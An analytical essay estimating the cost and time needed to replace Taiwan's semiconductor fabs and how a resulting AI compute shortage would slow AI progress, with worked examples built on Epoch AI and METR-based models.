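Intel and Samsung already have working 2 nm-class processes, so they wouldn't need TSMC's engineers to expand. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports that Intel makes some of its PC processors in high volume in Oregon on 18A, its newest process. Samsung makes Tesla's AI chips in Texas and a new AI chip for Nvidia.

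Patel guessed, without giving a calculation, that Intel and Samsung could support only 10 to 20 gigawatts of new AI computing a year by 2030 without Taiwan, when the industry would otherwise be adding hundreds. Customers would also have to redesign their chips for a different manufacturing process, and designing a chip takes more than a year.

Tesla and SpaceX plan to build a much larger site, Terafab, in Grimes County, Texas. Musk has spoken of 100,000 wafers a month at first and eventually a million, but the budget is too small for those volumes at TSMC's planned costs. The first phase is to cost about $16.8 billion, and county filings put all the phases at up to $119 billion. TSMC planned to spend $800,000 per wafer of monthly capacity on its first two Arizona fabs. At that rate, $16.8 billion would buy capacity for about 21,000 wafers a month, and $119 billion would buy about 150,000.

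Terafab would also depend on an existing chipmaker. Musk intends to use Intel's next manufacturing process, 14A, but Intel has no obligation to stay in the project. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that TSMC is also in talks, on the condition that it runs the fab. A state agreement gives December 2028 as the end of construction, which is hard to reconcile with the analyst's estimate of five to ten years reported by Focus Taiwan, unless the date covers only the first buildings. If Taiwan were lost in the next few years, Terafab could contribute a site, money and a committed buyer, but the manufacturing process would have to come from Intel or whatever remained of TSMC.

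### Would emergency powers beat Arizona's pace?

The first few fabs might be built faster than Arizona's first fab. A government could waive most of the permits that slowed construction in Arizona, and crews could work around the clock, as they did in Japan. Halving the 20 months that Arizona's first fab took to reach its first machines would save 10 months.

The later stages may also take less time than they did at the first fab. Tool move-in at the second fab is due to start in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). TSMC is aiming for volume production there in the third quarter of 2027, so it expects these stages to take a year or less, compared with 22 to 24 months at the first fab. If it succeeds and emergency powers also halve the construction time, a new fab could reach volume production about two years after groundbreaking.

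But TSMC did all this with help from Taiwan's engineers, contractors and suppliers. Nobody has tried to build leading-edge TSMC fabs without TSMC's home base, and money can't replace people who are dead or trapped on the island. For fabs that use TSMC's processes, I think this is the stronger argument unless many engineers get out. It's much weaker for Intel and Samsung, whose home teams and working fabs would be intact.

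Emergency powers would help the first fabs more than the last. Once a few companies had finished their cleanrooms, they would be waiting for machines from ASML, and waiving permits would not shorten that wait. Governments could speed up the whole program by paying Zeiss and ASML's other suppliers to expand, but they would need to do it years before the machines were due.

### What it would cost

The simplest way to update BCG and SIA's $350 billion estimate is to scale it by revenue. TSMC alone had $122 billion in revenue in 2025, compared with the $42 billion they assumed for all Taiwanese foundries. Scaling the estimate by that ratio gives $350 billion × 122 ÷ 42, or about $1 trillion.

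This estimate is crude because revenue can rise without new fabs. TSMC has raised its prices and now sells a larger share of high-priced chips, and neither change makes a cleanroom or an EUV machine more expensive. The same calculation with TSMC's expected 2026 sales of $176 billion gives almost $1.5 trillion, but the cost of replacing Taiwan's fabs can't have grown by nearly half in a year. Leaving out Taiwan's other foundries causes a smaller error in the other direction.

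Counting fabs gives a lower figure. According to Patel, a 3 nm wafer needs about 20 EUV exposures, and a machine exposes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time. One machine can therefore finish about 2,500 wafers a month. A fab of the size TSMC planned in Arizona, 25,000 wafers a month, would need about ten machines, so the 150 to 200 machines in Taiwan would equip 15 to 20 such fabs. The real number may be somewhat higher, because older EUV processes use fewer exposures per wafer.

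| Cost per fab | Where the figure comes from | 15 fabs | 20 fabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9.4 billion | Press estimate for a 2 nm fab in Taiwan | $141 billion | $188 billion |
| $20 billion | TSMC's 2022 plan for two fabs in Arizona | $300 billion | $400 billion |
| $25 billion | TSMC's later additions in Arizona | $375 billion | $500 billion |

The first row uses the figure of NT$300 billion per fab from TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Plans 2-nm Boost in Taiwan with Three New Fabs* (2025), which cites a Taiwanese newspaper. That figure is probably too low for this purpose. Cheaper construction in Taiwan can't explain such a large gap between it and the Arizona figures, and it may describe a smaller fab or only part of the equipment. The Arizona figures give $300 billion to $500 billion.

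That covers only the fabs that use EUV. Chips at 7 nm and below brought in 79 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but most of Taiwan's wafers are for older chips. Adding BCG and SIA's entire $350 billion as a rough ceiling for the older chips would bring the total to between $650 billion and $850 billion. This counts some leading-edge capacity twice, but it also uses 2021 prices and leaves out new packaging plants. The counted total is more trustworthy than the $1 trillion figure, but the two are close enough that a full replacement would probably cost high hundreds of billions of dollars.

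EUV machines would be a small part of the total cost. They cost an estimated $200 million to about $400 million each, so 150 to 200 of them would cost $30 billion to $80 billion. ASML will raise prices from 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML struggling to keep up with demand for chipmaking equipment*, but even doubled prices would be affordable in a program of this size.

The amount to replace keeps growing. TSMC plans to add 13 plants in Taiwan and five or six elsewhere. At Arizona prices, replacing those 13 would add $260 billion to $325 billion to the cost, or less if some are packaging plants. Replacing the equipment would also take longer. If TSMC takes half of ASML's 85 machines in 2027 and puts 70 percent of those in Taiwan, the island will have about 30 more by the end of that year. Replacing all of Taiwan's machines at 55 a year, half of the output ASML is considering for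 2028, would then take 3.3 to 4.2 years, slightly longer than at the start of 2027.

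## How long would the world be short of AI compute?

If the world permanently lost Taiwan's fabs, the AI accelerators already in data centers would keep running. Production of new ones would probably take about five years to return to its old level, assuming replacement fabs got half of ASML's EUV machines and enough experienced staff. By then, the world would have far less AI compute than if growth had continued, because AI compute has been growing so fast.

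### Stock and flow

The compute stock is all the AI accelerators in use, and the compute flow is the number added each year. Losing Taiwan would cut the flow but leave most of the stock untouched, because most of it is in other countries. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *AI chips* that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* puts the world's stock of AI compute at 20.2 million H100-equivalents on March 31, 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. For 2023, Epoch AI found faster growth, of roughly sixfold. If the stock also grows 2.5-fold a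 year, it will reach about 40 million by the end of 2026, and 60 percent of it will be less than a year old.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals, because there are few old chips compared with new ones. Retirements would matter much more once new chips stopped arriving. Epoch AI thinks a typical Nvidia chip lasts three to six years. Three years after a cutoff, about 94 percent of the stock would still be running if every chip lasted exactly six years, but none would be if every chip lasted only three.

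The world's stock of AI compute would probably stay level for a year or two before it shrank noticeably. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, assumes that the stock loses 30 percent a year. At that rate it would shrink by almost half in three years, even if surviving fabs kept making chips at a tenth of the old rate. But the 30 percent comes from failures among the 18,688 processors of Titan, a supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, and replacements installed there in 2017 lasted longer. Owners would also have good reason to keep old chips in service if they couldn't buy better ones.

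### When would the shortage be over?

The shortage could be said to end when yearly production regains its old level, when the total stock of AI compute catches up with its old trend, or when prices return to normal. These could happen years apart.

Prices are the hardest to predict because they also depend on demand. A deep recession could bring them down while production was still low, and growth in demand could keep them high after production recovered. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) described available compute as scarce in March 2026, before any cutoff, so prices at their 2026 level would still reflect a shortage.

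### The first months

Companies would first use up the chips they had in storage. The 2022 McKinsey study that Mickle described also found that many of the biggest US technology companies had enough chips to operate for several months before their businesses broke down.

That finding is of limited use for AI, because McKinsey studied chips in general, before the release of ChatGPT set off the rush for accelerators. Cloud companies now have more demand than they can serve. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* quotes Amazon's chief executive as saying that the company earns money from new capacity as fast as it adds it, so large reserves of unused accelerators seem unlikely. The number of accelerators in use would still grow for a while after a disruption, as companies installed the chips they had already received.

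Some of the chips in company inventories are also unfinished. Epoch AI estimates that fabs make the processor dies about 16 weeks before an AI chip ships, and that packaging happens about eight weeks before. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's inventory in the third quarter of 2025 included Blackwell chips with finished dies but no packaging or memory. If Taiwan's packaging plants stopped too, these chips would be useless until someone else could complete them.

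### A worked example

Suppose that after the loss of Taiwan, surviving fabs produce AI accelerators at 10 percent of the world's previous output for three years. New fabs then raise total output to 30 percent in the fourth year, 60 percent in the fifth and 100 percent in the sixth. These illustrative numbers roughly fit the three to four years needed to deliver enough EUV machines, plus a year to get the last ones producing.

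The losses are 90 percent of a year's output in each of the first three years, 70 percent in the fourth and 40 percent in the fifth. They add up to 3.8 years of production at the old rate.

This assumes that output would otherwise have stayed flat. The table compares that case with two in which output would have kept growing. Losses are cumulative and measured in years of production at the rate just before the cutoff.

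| Year | Actual output | Loss if output had stayed flat | Loss if it had grown 1.5-fold a year | Loss if it had grown 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 10% | 1.8 | 3.6 | 8.6 |
| 3 | 10% | 2.7 | 6.8 | 24 |
| 4 | 30% | 3.4 | 12 | 63 |
| 5 | 60% | 3.8 | 19 | 160 |
| 6 | 100% | 3.8 | 29 | 403 |

At the current growth rate, the loss after three years is nine times as large as in the flat case. That is easier to believe than the six-year figure, which is about 100 times as large as in the flat case. The six-year figure isn't realistic because it assumes that yearly output would have grown 244-fold, when capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI.

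A cutoff at the start of 2027 would leave the world with about 42 million H100-equivalents of AI compute at the end of that year, instead of 100 million. After three years it would have about 47 million instead of 625 million. These figures don't subtract chips that are retired.

The example also assumes that new chips are no better than old ones. GATE starts with computing power per dollar of hardware improving by 27.5 percent a year. If each wafer's computing power rose at the same rate, output in the sixth year would be 4.3 times the old level rather than equal to it. That would still be less than 2 percent of the level implied by a trend of 2.5-fold annual growth.

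The stock of AI compute might never return to its old trend. In the sixth year of the example, the world makes as much compute as it did in the year before the cutoff. If production then grew at its old pace, it would stay six years behind its old path. Even in the flat case, an industry running at 120 percent of its old output would need 19 years to make up the 3.8 years of lost output.

### Moving surviving capacity to AI

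The example assumes that AI keeps its old share of whatever advanced capacity survives. Governments or high prices could raise that share, leaving less for phones and personal computers.

Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest designers of AI chips, used only about 12 percent of the world's 3 to 5 nm processor output in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If 10 percent of that capacity had survived a disruption and made only AI chips, it could have supplied 83 percent (10 ÷ 12) of the dies those companies used.

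Far less capacity is left to divert to AI now. SemiAnalysis estimates that AI takes just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and will take 86 percent in 2027, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. If those shares applied to all advanced capacity, moving all of the surviving 10 percent to AI would provide only 17 percent of the AI output before the disruption in 2026 and 12 percent in 2027.

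The true figures are probably higher, because TSMC's 3 nm lines are only part of the world's advanced capacity. But Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD are all moving their accelerators to that process in 2026, so the 2025 calculation is badly out of date. Weak phone sales have already freed wafers for AI, so fewer are left to switch from phones to AI in an emergency.

Raising AI output from 10 to 17 percent of the old level for three years would reduce the loss in the flat case only from 3.8 years to 3.6.

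### Packaging, memory and the lack of slack

Even 10 percent could be too optimistic at first. Epoch AI estimates that the same four designers used more than 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025. Phone makers could therefore give up processor wafers, but they would have almost no CoWoS packaging to give up. Until another company could package the chips in volume, dies from surviving fabs might pile up unused.

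High-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory built into AI accelerators, comes mainly from South Korea. Memory accounted for 63 percent of spending on AI chip components in late 2025, up from 52 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. If Korea stayed out of the war, memory makers could keep producing and might build up a reserve while the world waited for processors. If the war reached Korea, the world would lose much of this memory, along with Samsung's processor fabs there, which are among the few alternatives to TSMC.

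The industry would also have almost no spare capacity when the crisis began. According to The Decoder, SemiAnalysis expects TSMC to fall short of demand for at least two more years. Stratechery reports that in January 2026, TSMC's CEO, C.C. Wei, said customers had told him their bottleneck was TSMC's chips, not electricity. Wei also said the company's 2026 spending would add almost nothing to supply that year and only a little in 2027. Fabs under construction outside Taiwan would help, but most of them wouldn't be ready if the cutoff came before 2028.

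### If Taiwan's fabs survive

The shortage would be much shorter if a blockade or power failure left the fabs intact. Suppose a blockade stopped production for six months and ruined the wafers in progress. At least another 16 weeks would pass between making the dies and shipping the chips, so the next accelerators would ship almost ten months after the blockade began. Buyers with three months of chips in storage would run short for about seven months.

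Past interruptions are a poor basis for estimating how long a blockade would last or how quickly production would recover. After the 1999 earthquake in Taiwan and the 2011 earthquake in Japan, repair crews could reach the fabs, and fabs elsewhere kept working. Neither earthquake stopped nine-tenths of the world's supply of any major type of chip. During a blockade, Taiwan might not receive fuel, chemicals or spare parts, and the stoppage would last until the governments involved settled the dispute.

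Hsinchu lost less than 2 percent of a year's production in the six-day power cut after the 1999 earthquake, yet memory prices tripled. Other conditions in the memory market may have contributed, but buyers clearly don't wait for a large physical shortage before bidding prices up.

A long blockade would also make it risky to invest in replacement fabs. A company that started building in the third month could find Taiwan's fabs running again before its own fab had sold any chips. Wei said in January that he was "very nervous" about TSMC's plans to spend $52 billion to $56 billion, even with strong demand, because careless investment could be a disaster for TSMC. Intel and Samsung would have the same worry during a blockade, so they would probably want governments to guarantee their sales before they built much.

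### What a shortage would do to AI progress

Writers on AI forecasting generally expect a war over Taiwan to slow AI progress by cutting off compute. Some complain that forecasts omit such a war or treat it only as a fight over AI. They say China might act for unrelated reasons, and before its leaders take advanced AI seriously. They also argue that the United States could keep its lead, because China relies on Taiwanese production too and the United States would probably stop selling it chips. The location of existing AI chips supports that argument, at least for the first few years.

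Estimates of the recovery time vary widely. One is that rivals would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. Another, from 2022, is that world chip production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. Twenty months looks too short to replace TSMC's volume, since it is barely enough time to build one fab. The 15-year estimate was made before TSMC's Arizona site began production and before Intel and Samsung made 2 nm-class chips.

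GATE might seem to offer a figure in between. It sets a "compute adjustment timescale" of two years, with a range of one to four, to represent how quickly investment can become usable compute. The two years come from a study of 635 fab projects between 1990 and 2020, which took an average of 1.6 to 2.2 years from construction to production, depending on the region. In the model, expanding faster costs disproportionately more. With the default settings, the cost of new compute rises by a factor of:

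((2x + 1)⁴ − 1) ÷ 8x

Here x is the compute added per year as a share of the existing stock. Adding half the stock in a year costs 3.75 times as much as it would without this friction, and adding an amount equal to the whole stock costs ten times as much.

The two-year figure describes normal conditions, in which companies build individual fabs while the rest of the industry keeps working, so it is not an estimate of how long recovery from losing Taiwan would take. GATE also doesn't represent fabs separately, so if a war destroyed the fabs but left the world's accelerators running, its formula would give the same cost for new compute as before.

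*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) links compute to AI progress more directly. It measures progress by the time horizon, a metric from METR, an organization that tests AI models. An AI agent with a one-hour time horizon completes half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. In the paper's model, progress depends on training compute and on better algorithms, and researchers need compute for the experiments that find those algorithms. If compute grows half as fast in this model, the time horizon eventually grows half as fast too.

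If compute growth slows after about 2028, as in OpenAI's own spending projections, the model forecasts that AI will be able to do month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Both results extrapolate from the 2019–2025 trend, and both assume a much milder slowdown than the loss of Taiwan would cause.

The evidence for the model is suggestive but limited. In two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the time horizon rose fairly steadily with training compute, and a single slope explained about 91 percent of the variation. The gains leveled off somewhat for the largest models, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive.

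Applied directly to the worked example, the rule implies that the compute stock would grow about 6 percent in the first year instead of 150 percent, and that AI progress would fall to about 6 percent of its old speed.

That is probably too pessimistic for the first few years. The rule assumes that algorithmic progress adjusts within months to a change in compute growth, which is reasonable only while compute is growing fast. In the model's underlying equation, researchers with a fixed amount of compute keep finding better algorithms, but more and more slowly:

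rate after t years = starting rate ÷ (1 + 0.92λt)

The 0.92 corresponds to compute growing 2.5-fold a year before the cutoff, and λ measures how strongly research speed depends on compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms have improved about 3.5-fold a year, which would account for 58 percent of recent progress. If compute stopped growing and λ were 1, AI progress would immediately fall to 58 percent of its old speed, and to about 15 percent after three years.

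The main objection is that AI systems might take over the research. Whitfill and colleagues treat compute as the only limit on algorithmic progress, which rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own software ever faster without more hardware. Someone who expects that soon would expect the loss of Taiwan to matter much less. But AI systems doing research would also need accelerators to run on and to test their ideas, so a fixed stock would still constrain them.

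The leading AI companies could also avoid the shortage for a time by taking compute from others. Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. A company that used a tenth of the world's stock and tripled its compute every year would need 30 percent of the stock after one year and 90 percent after two. It could keep up that pace for a year, perhaps a little longer, if it could outbid other users.
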